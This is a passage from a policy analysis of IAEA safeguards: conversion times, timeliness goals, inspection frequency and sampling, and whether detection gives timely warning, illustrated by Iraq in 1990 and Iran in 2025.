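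Kuperman and colleagues give a higher figure for what accounting could miss at a plant that handles 800 tonnes a year. They assume a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent, or roughly 75 kilograms of plutonium a year. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss, with no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 times the uncertainty, which is 246 kilograms, or more than 30 SQs. They would have very little chance of detecting from the accounts that a single SQ was missing.

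These calculations cover only accounting. Seals and cameras could reveal a removal that the accounts miss. Kuperman and colleagues consider them useful but no substitute for better measurement, because they can't cover every part of such a plant. Cochran's correction is well founded for the few countries it applies to. For a country with reactors and no reprocessing plant, the IAEA's one to three months still assumes extensive preparation by the state.

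### Uranium below 20 per cent

The last row has the widest range and the weakest support. Cochran accepted the lower end of three months but thought twelve months was too long. If a state had a small secret enrichment plant, or converted a declared one, he thought the time could be "on the order of weeks to months", depending on the plant's size and technology.

Enrichment time is roughly the amount of enrichment work left to do divided by the plant's capacity. Both quantities vary enormously within this one row. The row takes in natural uranium, power-station fuel and HALEU enriched to just under 20 per cent. Most of the effort of enrichment comes at the beginning, when there is the most material to process. DFAT's figures for producing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, close to one SQ, show how much of the work is complete at each level:

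| Enrichment reached | Share of the work complete | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural uranium) | 0% | 100% |
| 3.6% (power-station fuel) | 64% | 36% |
| 19.9% | 90% | 10% |
| 93% (weapons-grade) | 100% | 0% |

A plant that would need twelve months to produce this amount from natural uranium would need a little over four months starting from power-station fuel, and about five weeks starting from uranium enriched to 19.9 per cent. A larger plant that could do it from natural uranium in three months would need only about nine days from 19.9 per cent. Adding the one to three weeks for metal and parts gives a total of 16 to 30 days, compared with an IAEA minimum of three months. These figures slightly understate the time a state would need, because a plant designed for one level of enrichment works less efficiently at another.

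In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) allowed for that inefficiency when they modelled a commercial plant big enough to fuel about 30 large reactors. In an idealised calculation, the plant produced about nine SQs of weapons-grade uranium a day until its stock of low-enriched uranium ran out. A more realistic calculation roughly halved that rate and cut the total obtainable from a given stock to about a sixth. Even so, the plant could produce 13 SQs in three days of enrichment if it began with a month's stock, and a plant an eighth of the size could produce 1.7.

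Those three days do not include the time to reconfigure the plant, and Goldston and colleagues offer their scenarios only as a rough guide to the main factors. The product would also need one to three weeks of further work. But unless reconfiguration took a couple of months, a state with a plant like this could finish well before the IAEA's three-month minimum.

A change in technology may explain part of the mismatch. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who said that an older gaseous diffusion plant takes months to return to full output after a change in what it produces, while a modern centrifuge plant takes hours. A range that starts at three months makes more sense for diffusion plants.

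Miller also pointed out that the IAEA has become much more likely to catch secret production at a declared enrichment plant since 1995, when inspectors began collecting dust from surfaces inside the plants and having it analysed for traces of high-enriched uranium. Better detection can make up for a shorter conversion time if the state is trying to hide, but it helps much less against breakout, when the state has stopped hiding and only the speed of the plant matters.

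### The case for one table

The IAEA can defend the table as a rating of materials that applies equally to every country. The agency's head of safeguards had asked for more consistency around the world, and Larrimore then helped draft the Safeguards Criteria, a set of inspection rules that took effect in 1991. Setting a different conversion time for each country would have required officials to judge each government's technical skill, which would have been awkward because members with large nuclear industries already complained of too many inspections.

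Larrimore acknowledges that uniform criteria have a drawback. He considers them suitable for states that mean to keep their promises, but says that Iraq, North Korea and Iran showed they were not enough for suspected violators. The results can also look odd, because the IAEA assumes for planning purposes that countries have finished weapons workshops when they almost certainly have none, yet its table doesn't account for the size of the enrichment plants its inspectors visit.

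Larrimore proposed in 2009 that the IAEA change its detection target for low-enriched uranium in some states. DFAT considered adding a category between low-enriched and high-enriched uranium, or moving the boundary between them, but warned that finer categories could make the system more rigid. It leaned towards keeping the formal categories as they were and giving officials guidelines for using their judgement.

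The IAEA now draws up a separate inspection plan for many countries, based on the routes by which each could acquire weapons material. It considers factors such as the country's existing nuclear plants and technical abilities, so planners can allow for a large enrichment plant even though the conversion-time table still gives three to twelve months for the uranium inside it.

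## How conversion times set the frequency of inspections

The IAEA uses conversion times to decide how often inspectors should visit. It does so through timeliness goals, the target times within which inspectors should detect the abrupt diversion of one SQ. Under the IAEA glossary of 2001, detection time should roughly match conversion time in any state that might have hidden plants. To find a loss within a month, inspectors have to look about once a month, so each goal implies a number of checks a year:

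| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Checks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use, as metal | 7–10 days | One month | About 12 |
| Unirradiated direct-use, as compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month | About 12 |
| Irradiated direct-use | 1–3 months | Three months | About 4 |
| Indirect-use | 3–12 months | One year | 1 |

The goals date from the 1970s and follow advice from SAGSI. According to Larrimore, the IAEA changed them only once in 40 years, when it lengthened the goal for spent fuel in some countries. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains that officials set the goals by estimating how long each step from diverted material to a weapon would take.

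### Why a month for a ten-day job

Each goal is close to the slow end of the material's range of conversion times, except for metal, where the goal is three or four times the conversion time. If a state takes plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection and needs ten days to make the parts, it finishes nearly three weeks before the inspectors return. A state working at the fast end of the other ranges could also finish before the next inspection. For example, if it can process spent fuel in one month, it could finish two months before a quarterly check.

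The detection goal for metal does not match its conversion time, partly because the inspection rules put all unirradiated direct-use material in one category with one goal, while the conversion table separates metal from compounds. A goal that matched metal's conversion time would require inspections about once a week.

The 2001 rule required only an approximate match, and it made detection time just one factor in the inspection goal. The standard safeguards agreement also requires the IAEA to keep the number and intensity of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. Even so, a month is a loose approximation of seven to ten days. A better defence of monthly inspections is that the conversion times assume a state has already built every plant and rehearsed every process. A monthly check may well give early enough warning if the state still has preparations to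 make, but with a fully prepared state it would do so only by chance, unless the material is also monitored between visits.

### What inspectors have to establish

The IAEA's inspection goal for a site has a quantity component and a timeliness component. The quantity component requires inspectors to do enough work to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more over an accounting period, usually a year, and that the site has not secretly produced or separated direct-use material. The timeliness component requires them to check often enough to conclude that nobody has abruptly diverted one SQ during the calendar year.

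The quantity component depends mainly on the annual stocktaking. The operator counts and measures everything on site, and inspectors verify the result at the same time or shortly afterwards. They then compare the stock with what the books say should be there:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

For example, a fuel plant might start the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receive 800 and ship 790. It should have 110 kilograms left. If it finds 106, four kilograms are unaccounted for.

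At a site that handles only sealed items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the discrepancy should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. A plant that handles powder will almost always show some discrepancy. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.5 per cent at a plutonium fuel plant, which is four kilograms on a throughput of 800, so the four missing kilograms in the example would not prove that any material had been diverted.

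Interim inventory checks serve the timeliness component. Between stocktakings, inspectors update the book figure from the plant's records and verify that the material is still there. These checks do not close a full material balance, so they can easily miss a protracted diversion.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, reports in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017) that in 2000 inspectors fully met the timeliness goals at 85 per cent of the sites with direct-use material and partly met them at another 7 per cent. The IAEA counted a goal as partly met if inspectors had done the required work in more than 70 per cent of the intervals when the site held at least one SQ, and had not overrun certain other deadlines by more than 30 per cent. On a monthly schedule, inspectors could miss three months in the year and still partly meet the goal.

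A missed check is not evidence of diversion, and the IAEA gave more weight to the quantity component when it drew its conclusions. That weighting makes sense for establishing whether material is missing but is less helpful for establishing whether anyone would have noticed in time.

### Seals, cameras and continuous presence

If a seal on a container shows no tampering, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement instead of measuring the material again on every visit. Many power reactors now run for about 18 months between refuellings, so the core may be closed when the annual inventory falls due. Inspectors then rely on the seal they applied at the previous inventory, and they verify the fuel when the operator next opens the core.

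A seal or a camera makes each visit more informative, but it gives an earlier warning only if someone sees the result before the next visit. If a camera stores its pictures on site, a removal on the second of the month may go unseen until an inspector visits on the thirtieth. Remote transmission solves this problem if the state allows it and the equipment keeps working. At the end of 2013, the IAEA had 278 surveillance and radiation-monitoring systems sending data from 123 sites in 22 states.

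The standard agreement allows enough inspection for continuous coverage of plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or high-enriched uranium. Inspectors witness the main operations, record measurements and verify the operator's data as the work proceeds. At some plants, instruments can do part of this, so inspectors may not need to be there all the time. Where coverage is continuous, the gap between a month and ten days mostly disappears for abrupt diversion. The gap is mainly a problem at smaller or less active sites that hold more than one SQ and have no live monitoring.

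### How many items to check

On each visit, inspectors also have to decide how many items to measure. Suppose a store holds *N* similar items, and *d* of them together contain one SQ. If inspectors check a fraction *f* of the items at random, each dummy has a chance of about 1 − *f* of escaping, and all *d* dummies escape with a chance of about (1 − *f*)^*d*. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing the diversion, gives the number of items to check:

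*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

The IAEA rounds *n* up to the next whole number. It commonly plans for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the material and the purpose of the check, so β is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.1.

In a store of 100 items, each containing two kilograms of plutonium, *d* is four at the present SQ of eight kilograms. Inspectors have to check 44 items for a 90 per cent chance of detection. If the SQ were four kilograms, *d* would be two and they would have to check 69.

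The formula assumes that the state has emptied whole items and that the instrument always detects a dummy. A state could also take a small amount from many items. If it took the eight kilograms evenly from all 100, every item would be 4 per cent short, and inspectors would need to measure only one, with an instrument precise enough to detect the shortage. Inspectors therefore divide the sample between quick methods that detect empty items and slower, more exact ones that detect small shortages.

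### Would halving the SQ double the inspections?

The same formula can test Moore's estimate that halving the plutonium SQ would require inspections about twice as often. In the example, the number of items rises from 44 to 69, or by 57 per cent. The increase depends on the planned detection probability:

| Planned chance of detection | Items to check at 8 kg | Items to check at 4 kg | Increase |
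|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 | 69 | 57% |
| 50% | 16 | 30 | 88% |
| 20% | 6 | 11 | 83% |

Before rounding, halving the SQ multiplies the sample by 1 + β^(1/*d*), where *d* is the number of items in the old SQ. This factor is always less than two, so "about twice" is a fair upper limit on the extra measuring. The factor approaches two when the items are small, because *d* is then large. With items of 100 grams, it would be about 1.97 at 90 per cent detection.

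But these are extra items to check per visit, and Moore's claim was about the number of visits. The timeliness goals depend on the category of material. Unirradiated plutonium has a one-month goal whether the significant quantity is eight kilograms or four, so the formula is no reason to inspect more often.

Moore instead describes inspections as frequent enough that nobody can divert an SQ between them, with the frequency depending on how much material a site can produce or store. On that description, he is right about a site where material builds up steadily, because a plant that could accumulate eight kilograms in two months could accumulate four in one month. But he is wrong about a store that already holds 200 kilograms, because a state could remove either amount in an afternoon.

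A lower SQ might also shorten the conversion times, as Cochran pointed out, and so justify a shorter goal and more visits. It would bring in more sites too. Under the reporting rules Heinonen describes, timeliness counted only while a site held at least one SQ, so a laboratory with six kilograms of plutonium would start to need monthly checks.

The IAEA would have no right to make routine monthly inspections at the smallest of these sites. The standard agreement allows at most one routine inspection a year at a site whose stock and annual throughput are both five effective kilograms or less, and an effective kilogram of plutonium is one kilogram. A site with 4.5 kilograms of plutonium would be subject to this limit even though it would hold more than one of the new SQs.

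Moore's figure is a reasonable rough guide to the extra work at some sites, but it is too simple as a rule for inspection frequency. His broader point that a lower significant quantity (SQ) would be expensive still holds.

### The chance that a visit comes in time

Sampling gives the chance of finding a diversion once inspectors are in the room. They also have to be in the room soon enough. If visits come at random, at an average rate of *k* a year, the chance that at least one falls within a window of *w* years is:

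1 − e^(−*kw*)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The product *kw* is the average number of visits in a window of that length. With 12 visits a year and a ten-day window, *kw* is 12 × 10/365, or about 0.33, and the chance of at least one visit is 28 per cent. To raise the chance to 90 per cent, inspectors would have to visit about 84 times a year, or about once every four days.

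The same calculation for the other materials shows that metal is less of an exception than it looks:

| Material | Random visits a year | Chance of a visit if the state works at the fastest rate | Chance at the slowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use, as metal | 12 | 21% | 28% |
| Unirradiated direct-use, as compounds, mixtures or scrap | 12 | 21% | 50% |
| Irradiated direct-use | 4 | 28% | 63% |
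| Indirect-use | 1 | 22% | 63% |

At the fastest conversion rate, the chance is between 21 and 28 per cent for every category. Metal differs only because its range of conversion times is so narrow that even a slow conversion finishes early.

These are the chances of a visit, and the chances of detection are lower because the IAEA multiplies the chance of looking at the right time by the chance of recognising what is there. With a 28 per cent chance of a visit and a 90 per cent chance that the sample includes a dummy, the chance of catching the diversion within ten days is about 25 per cent. An inspector who arrives on the ninth day also leaves the Board of Governors with one day to act. Monthly checks are much better at detecting a diversion eventually than at detecting it in time, because the containers are still empty on day 11 and a later visit would probably expose the theft.

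Random visits have an advantage over regular ones because a state that knows the dates can start converting material just after an inspection. It would run no risk of a visit in the first ten days if visits were monthly on fixed dates, but a 28 per cent risk if there were 12 random visits a year, whichever day it started.

A purely random schedule would often miss the one-month goal, because with 12 random visits a year there is a 37 per cent chance that no inspector comes in the month after a diversion. Visits every ten days, about 37 a year, would guarantee one within any ten-day window, though perhaps on the last day. It therefore makes sense to keep a regular schedule and add some surprise visits, which is roughly what the standard agreement provides for. The agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice for routine inspections at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent,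 and a week elsewhere, but lets the IAEA make some routine inspections unannounced.

Even with enough money, inspectors could not visit every site 84 times a year, because the agreement limits routine inspection in person-days. A person-day is up to eight hours of access for one inspector. The limit for reactors and sealed stores is 50 person-days a year, so one inspector could make at most 50 one-day visits to a sealed plutonium store, which would give a 75 per cent chance of a visit within ten days. Other sites with more than five kilograms of plutonium have a limit of at least 450 person-days, which would allow 84 visits with several inspectors each.

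The IAEA inspects far less than it is allowed to. In countries with the most favourable inspection status, inspectors spent 458 person-days at eight reprocessing plants in 2015, or about 57 per plant, according to Heinonen's figures. Budgets and governments' tolerance for inspections probably limit the number of visits long before the legal maximum does.

### Making fewer visits count for more

The IAEA has tried to make each inspection a stronger deterrent by making it harder to predict. At fuel fabrication plants, it combines random inspections at short notice with "mailbox" declarations, which are time-stamped electronic records of operations that the operator submits regularly and cannot withdraw. Inspectors compare these records with what they find at the plant, and an operator who has submitted a false entry cannot correct it after learning that they are coming. Because inspectors might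 check any transfer, the IAEA treats this scheme as covering all domestic transfers.

Random visits also make it riskier for a state to borrow material from one site to hide a shortage at another. The older remedy was to inspect both sites at nearly the same time, so that the state could not present the same fuel twice.

Gas centrifuge enrichment plants have their own inspection arrangement. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to take samples and look for changes, while the operator protects sensitive details of the technology. These visits are meant to detect enrichment above the level the plant has declared, as well as missing material.

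By the end of 2013 the IAEA was using short-notice inspection schemes at 46 sites in 13 states and had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 sites in 23 states. These sites are few compared with the several hundred under safeguards, but they include some of the types of plant where a fixed timetable would be weakest.

The enrichment plants also show that 12, four and one inspections a year are only a starting point. Low-enriched uranium has a one-year timeliness goal, yet in 2015 inspectors made 81 visits to five enrichment plants in states with favourable status, or about 16 each. These plants need much closer attention because they could turn the material into high-enriched uranium.

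### Integrated safeguards and longer goals

Since the early 2000s, the IAEA has relaxed the inspection schedule for some states under "integrated safeguards". A state qualifies if it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, and if the IAEA has reached the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. The IAEA can draw this conclusion only if it finds no sign of diversion and no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the state.

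The longer goal for spent fuel, a year instead of three months, is safe only if the IAEA is right that the state has no hidden reprocessing plant. If a state successfully hid one, the IAEA would miss the plant and also inspect the fuel less often.

The IAEA reviews the broader conclusion every year and can withdraw it. For 2019, it could not draw the conclusion for one state that had previously had it (IAEA 2020). Under the 2001 rules, longer timely-detection goals are available only while the conclusion stands.

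Judging by Heinonen's figures, the change saved less travel than one might expect. In 2010, eight power reactors in states without an additional protocol received 32 inspections, or four each, as a three-month goal implies. Reactors under integrated safeguards averaged 3.9. By 2015 their average had fallen to 3.4, still well above one a year, presumably because inspectors also had to check refuelling and fuel movements. Visits had also become shorter, and the total inspection time at each reactor fell from about nine person-days a year to just under seven.

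### The state-level concept

Integrated safeguards began with standard plans for each type of plant, adjusted for states in good standing. The IAEA has since developed a broader method, the state-level concept, in which planners consider a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. They write a separate plan for each state, which the IAEA carries out through a yearly schedule. By August 2014, 53 states had such plans, all of them under integrated safeguards.

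The IAEA criticised its older rules, the Safeguards Criteria, for listing activities without stating their purpose. Inspectors could complete every item and lose sight of the diversion they were supposed to detect. The newer method begins with acquisition path analysis, which identifies the routes by which a state might obtain weapons material. This analysis is based only on technical plausibility, not on the government's intentions.

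The IAEA gives the example of a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. In one possible path, the state diverts uranium from the plant, secretly makes it into targets, irradiates the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and separates the plutonium at a hidden site. Planners set an objective to detect each of these four steps, then look for suitable measures. Accounting might reveal the missing uranium, an inspection might reveal the misuse of the reactor, and satellite images or a visit under the additional protocol might reveal the hidden site. Inspectors who missed one step could still detect the others.

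How often inspectors look for each step depends on its priority. Planners give more weight to steps the state could readily carry out, steps that many paths share, and material close to usable in a weapon. They also consider whether the IAEA can detect the step effectively. The plan also depends on features of the state such as the quality of its national accounting, whether it allows remote monitoring, and how promptly it answers questions. For a state with a modest nuclear programme and good records, this could mean fewer visits to spent fuel and more attention to imports or research.

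Governments questioned the concept when the IAEA presented it to the Board of Governors in 2013, and the agency held six technical meetings with them in the first seven months of 2014. It assured them that it would use only factual information, leave out political considerations, and avoid moving inspection work from one group of states to another. Larrimore recalls the slogan "differentiation without discrimination" from the earlier planning. In practice, differentiation is hard to separate from discrimination. A single monthly goal is crude, but any government can see that it also applies to its neighbours. Tailored plans may use inspectors' time better, but they are harder for outsiders to compare, especially as the IAEA keeps them internal.

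The concept also needs a way to measure whether a plan is good enough. *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level* calls performance targets an essential part of the concept, because planners need them to decide how often and how thoroughly to apply each measure. For declared material, planners can still set a target as the chance of detecting one SQ within a given time. Targets for undeclared activities are harder to set. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* reports that the IAEA seemed likely to express them as the frequency of certain analyses at headquarters and, where possible, of visits.

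Such a target specifies how often analysts look but not how likely they are to find anything. Reviewing satellite pictures four times a year might give a high chance of noticing a large new building and almost no chance of noticing equipment inside an old one. In a paper on timely detection under the state-level concept, Larrimore asked what basis the agency had for deciding how often to evaluate signs of undeclared activity, and whether it had legal grounds to set time limits for detecting it. He wanted inspectors to aim for "early warning" of weapons development and to keep time goals for detecting diverted plutonium and uranium.

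### Which numbers remain in use

The 2022 glossary has no entry for the timeliness goal among its safeguards concepts, and it omits the figures of one month, three months and one year. The nearest replacement is the "technical objective performance target", which is how far a state's plan should go towards a given objective. The IAEA's example is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a set period. Planners can vary both the probability and the period by state, whereas under the old goal the period was fixed for each type of material.

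The older system still underlies the newer one. The same glossary keeps the inspection goal, with its quantity and timeliness components, uses conversion times to determine timely detection under the Safeguards Criteria, and ties the frequency of inspection to "timeliness detection goals". The IAEA's 2014 document, which lists the three periods, keeps the Criteria as the primary basis for work at declared sites in states without the broader conclusion. For those states, the normal starting point is still 12, four or one inspections a year.

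Outsiders had less information about timeliness in states under integrated safeguards when Heinonen examined it in 2017. Internal guidelines still required minimum timeliness goals for each site and state, but the IAEA's annual implementation report had stopped giving the results. The 2010 report combined timeliness and quantity in a single figure. The 2015 report included more about the cost of inspections but gave no figures for meeting the goals.

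## Whether detection leaves time to act: Iraq in 1990 and Iran since 2025

The IAEA aims for timely detection, which means noticing a diversion before the state has finished its weapon parts. Timely warning is a stricter standard, which requires other governments to find out early enough to stop the state from getting a bomb, by diplomacy, sanctions or force.

The warning window is the conversion time minus the delay before anyone notices. If conversion takes *C* days, inspectors notice after *D* days and governments need *R* days to act, the warning is timely only if:

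*C* − *D* ≥ *R*

If a state takes plutonium metal and needs ten days to make weapon parts from it, an inspector who notices after four days leaves governments six days to act. A live camera that shows the theft leaves them all ten. If they need thirty, no improvement in inspection will give them enough time, because the warning can't be longer than the conversion time.

There are two ways around this limit. Someone may notice the state's preparations before it diverts any material, which adds warning time. Or governments can keep the state from holding material that is so close to use in a weapon, which makes *C* longer. The same limit would apply to a ban on AI agents. If turning a tool into an agent takes a day, a verifier who watches only for the conversion can give at most a day's warning.

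### Wohlstetter's argument

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter did most to turn this point into a policy argument. In *Spreading the Bomb Without Quite Breaking the Rules* (1976), he warned that within about ten years many countries could come within hours of a bomb without clearly breaking any agreement. They could openly stockpile plutonium and highly enriched uranium for research or as reactor fuel, and inspectors would correctly report that nothing was missing.

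He compared such a country with the United States in the spring of 1947. The world regarded the United States as the only nuclear power, but its bombs were in pieces in crates and it had no skilled teams to assemble them. He argued that under the export rules of 1976, a country that had renounced nuclear weapons could legally be closer to exploding a plutonium bomb than the United States had been then.

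Wohlstetter wrote that "safeguards imply timely warning", and concluded that nobody can effectively safeguard material that is only weeks, days or hours from use in a bomb. He thought the United States partly recognised this, since it refused to export plants that separate plutonium or enrich uranium, yet exported their products. Between mid-1968 and the spring of 1976 it sent 104 kilograms of separated plutonium (13 SQs) to Japan and 349 kilograms (nearly 44 SQs) to West Germany, and more than three tonnes of high-enriched uranium to the two countries combined.

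The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control, suggested that civilian plutonium might be made unusable in weapons without further difficult processing. With strict international control, this would have given two to three years' warning. Scientists qualified that claim almost at once. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal to the United Nations that followed, judged that inspection alone would not work, so it proposed international ownership of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and governments ended up relying on inspection.

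Wohlstetter wanted export agreements to treat the accumulation of weapons-usable material as a violation in itself, even if the state accounted for all of it. He argued that better inspection would be useful only under such agreements. But he also pointed out that most past forecasts of rapid nuclear spread had been wrong. The forecasters had assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so, but whether its government wanted one mattered more. A short conversion time is therefore little evidence that a state will build a bomb.

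### Timely warning in American law

Congress wrote the idea into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The United States often keeps the right to approve or refuse what other countries do with nuclear fuel it has supplied. Before approving reprocessing, the Secretary of Energy must find that it will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. In judging that risk, the Secretary must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would learn of a diversion "well in advance of the time" when the state could turn the material into a bomb.

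*U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) traces what happened to this rule. Senator John Glenn, one of its main sponsors, considered it the most important part of the bill for preventing proliferation. The rule requires more than the IAEA offers, since the agency has said that timely warning isn't its job.

Officials soon disagreed about what the standard measured. Leonard Weiss, who had worked on the bill for Glenn, held that the standard was essentially technical and depended on how fast a state could work and how soon anyone would notice. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, did not go quite as far, but thought a technical assessment of conversion time was crucial. The Reagan administration took a broader view, and in its 1987 agreement with Japan it also weighed Japan's industrial and scientific abilities and various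 political and trade indicators.

Greenberg argues that this reading makes the rule redundant, because the Secretary already has to weigh political factors in judging the overall risk of proliferation. That seems right about the text, but the technical reading would have been very hard to apply to Japan. The IAEA estimates that separated plutonium can be converted into weapon parts in a few weeks at most, so the United States would have had to refuse Japan, a close ally, whatever it thought of Japan's intentions.

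More exceptions followed. In 1984 the United States gave Sweden and Norway 30 years' advance consent to have their spent fuel reprocessed in Britain or France. The agreement with Japan allowed reprocessing in Japan itself, including at plants not yet built. The General Accounting Office objected that nobody could be confident of timely warning over three decades, but the Senate voted 53 to 30 against a resolution to block the agreement. By 1996 an agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear community, had dropped the consent requirement altogether. Greenberg thinks a court would be unlikely to intervene now.

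### Too long to catch a diversion, too short for diplomacy

Cochran applied the same test to the IAEA's numbers in 2005. He found it puzzling that the agency gave itself a month to notice a loss of metal. He also argued that both the month and the conversion time were far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a weapon. The IAEA's staff would not have time to write their report for the Board of Governors, nor would the Board have time to report to the Security Council.

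Cochran considered a month too long because it exceeds the conversion time, so inspectors may come too late, but also too short for diplomacy, so even detection on the first day might not help. He recommended setting each detection goal at the lower end of the conversion range, which for metal would be seven days. If the state needed ten days, detection on the seventh would leave three days to respond.

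He therefore put more weight on restricting what countries may own. He wanted countries without nuclear weapons to have no more than one SQ of separated plutonium or high-enriched uranium, no reprocessing plants of pilot size or larger, and no enrichment plants. This is close to Wohlstetter's remedy and meets the same resistance. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all had enrichment plants by then, and the NPT promises its members access to civil nuclear technology.

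### The reply from deterrence

Defenders of safeguards can answer that detection doesn't have to leave time to stop a bomb, because paragraph 28 also refers to deterrence "by the risk of early detection". A government considering diversion weighs the value of a bomb against the chance of discovery and the penalty that would follow. That penalty can deter even if it comes after the first bomb is built, since sanctions that begin a year later may still last for decades.

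This is a good answer for most governments in most years, and it justifies monthly checks, because eventual discovery is enough to bring punishment. It is less convincing for a government that expects the bomb to protect it from punishment, because such a government has a strong reason to finish before anyone can act. The calculation also changes for a government that already faces sanctions and expects war, because discovery would do it little further harm and a bomb looks more valuable. Iraq was in that position in the autumn of 1990.

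### Iraq's crash programme

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and within days the Security Council imposed a trade embargo. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, then ordered a crash programme to build one nuclear weapon by about April 1991. Because Iraq's secret enrichment effort had not produced enough uranium, the plan was to take high-enriched uranium from research-reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad. The Soviet Union and France had supplied this fuel, and it was under IAEA safeguards.

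The most useful fuel was roughly 14 kilograms of fresh uranium enriched to 80 per cent and about 12 kilograms of lightly used uranium enriched to 93 per cent. The uranium-235 in it came to:

(14 × 0.80) + (12 × 0.93) ≈ 22 kilograms

This was about nine-tenths of an SQ. Other fuel had spent longer in a reactor and brought the total at the site above one SQ.

Inspectors came only about twice a year, less often than the goals for direct-use material would suggest, probably in part because of the SQ threshold. The fresh fuel contained about 11 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half an SQ, so on its own it would not have required monthly visits. Iraq's planners intended to combine it with fuel from another category.

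In November 1990 inspectors visited Tuwaitha and correctly found all the fuel in place. Iraq had already decided to divert fuel and was preparing to process it elsewhere on the same site, but had not yet removed any. Routine inspections covered the declared fuel and the agreed measuring points and did not include searching other buildings, so the visit gave no warning of the planned diversion.

The next routine inspection would have fallen in about May 1991. If Iraq had taken the fuel the day after the November visit and kept to its plan, it would have finished about a month before the inspectors returned. With monthly visits, an inspector would have found the fuel missing by late December, more than three months before Iraq's target date. Monthly visits would have given this much warning because Iraq still had months of work to do, unlike the fully prepared state assumed in the IAEA's conversion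 times.

It is harder to say whether governments would have used three months well. The American-led coalition began its air campaign on 17 January 1991, 168 days after the invasion of Kuwait, even though the invasion was an open and undisputed act of war. By late December the coalition had an army in place and could have acted quickly on news about Tuwaitha, but one starting from nothing that month probably could not have.

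The bombing, part of a war over Kuwait, stopped the programme before Iraq had extracted the uranium it needed for a weapon. Work on the rest of the bomb was also behind schedule, so Iraq would probably have missed its deadline anyway. Inspectors returned in May 1991 with much wider powers under the ceasefire terms and eventually accounted for the fuel, the last of which left Iraq in February 1994. Safeguards did not detect the crash programme, and the outside world learned of it only in 1995, after Kamel had fled to Jordan.

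The episode still offers some support for the view that safeguards deter diversion. Iraq spent most of the 1980s, and a great deal of money, on secret enrichment while it had this fuel in store. It turned to the safeguarded fuel only when it was under embargo and expecting an attack. Fear of discovery may have kept Iraq from diverting the fuel sooner, but a government that wanted an arsenal would also have had little use for material that could make only one bomb.

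### What the IAEA changed after Iraq

The larger shock in 1991 was Iraq's secret enrichment programme, part of which had run close to buildings that inspectors regularly visited. North Korea then turned out to have concealed some of its past plutonium production. The IAEA therefore aimed its reforms mostly at finding undeclared plants, and it left the one-month goal and the conversion times unchanged.

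In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA could ask for special inspections at undeclared places. It also asked states to report new plants earlier. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), states previously had to submit a plant's design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but the new rule, modified Code 3.1, requires them to do so as soon as they decide to build. In 1997 the Board approved the model text of the additional protocol, which Cochran notes took the IAEA's staff four years of work.

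Unlike frequent visits, these reforms add warning time by informing inspectors of a plant when the state decides to build it. Inspectors may then have years to ask what the plant is for, compared with days or weeks if they find an empty container. The reforms depend on the state's cooperation, and Iran stopped applying both modified Code 3.1 and the additional protocol in February 2021.

### How inspectors lost sight of Iran's uranium

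On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, which allows it to go to the Security Council without proof of diversion. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June.

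Israel began bombing Iran that day, 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

The IAEA estimated Iran's stock as of 13 June from earlier inspections, Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records. Nearly all of it was in the chemical form that enrichment plants use. The agency gives the highest enrichment in each batch, so multiplying by that figure gives an upper limit on the uranium-235:

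| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | SQs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 if high-enriched, 0.5 if low-enriched |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |

For the top row, 440.9 × 0.60 = 264.5 kilograms, and 264.5 ÷ 25 = 10.6 SQs. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms. The other eight kilograms, about a fifth of an SQ, were an estimate.

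On 30 July, 47 days after the bombing began, the IAEA wrote to remind Iran that the agency's timeliness goal for one significant quantity (SQ) of high-enriched uranium was one month, and that a check was therefore overdue. Iran's stock was more than ten SQs, in a form that, according to the agency's table, could be converted into weapon parts in one to three weeks.

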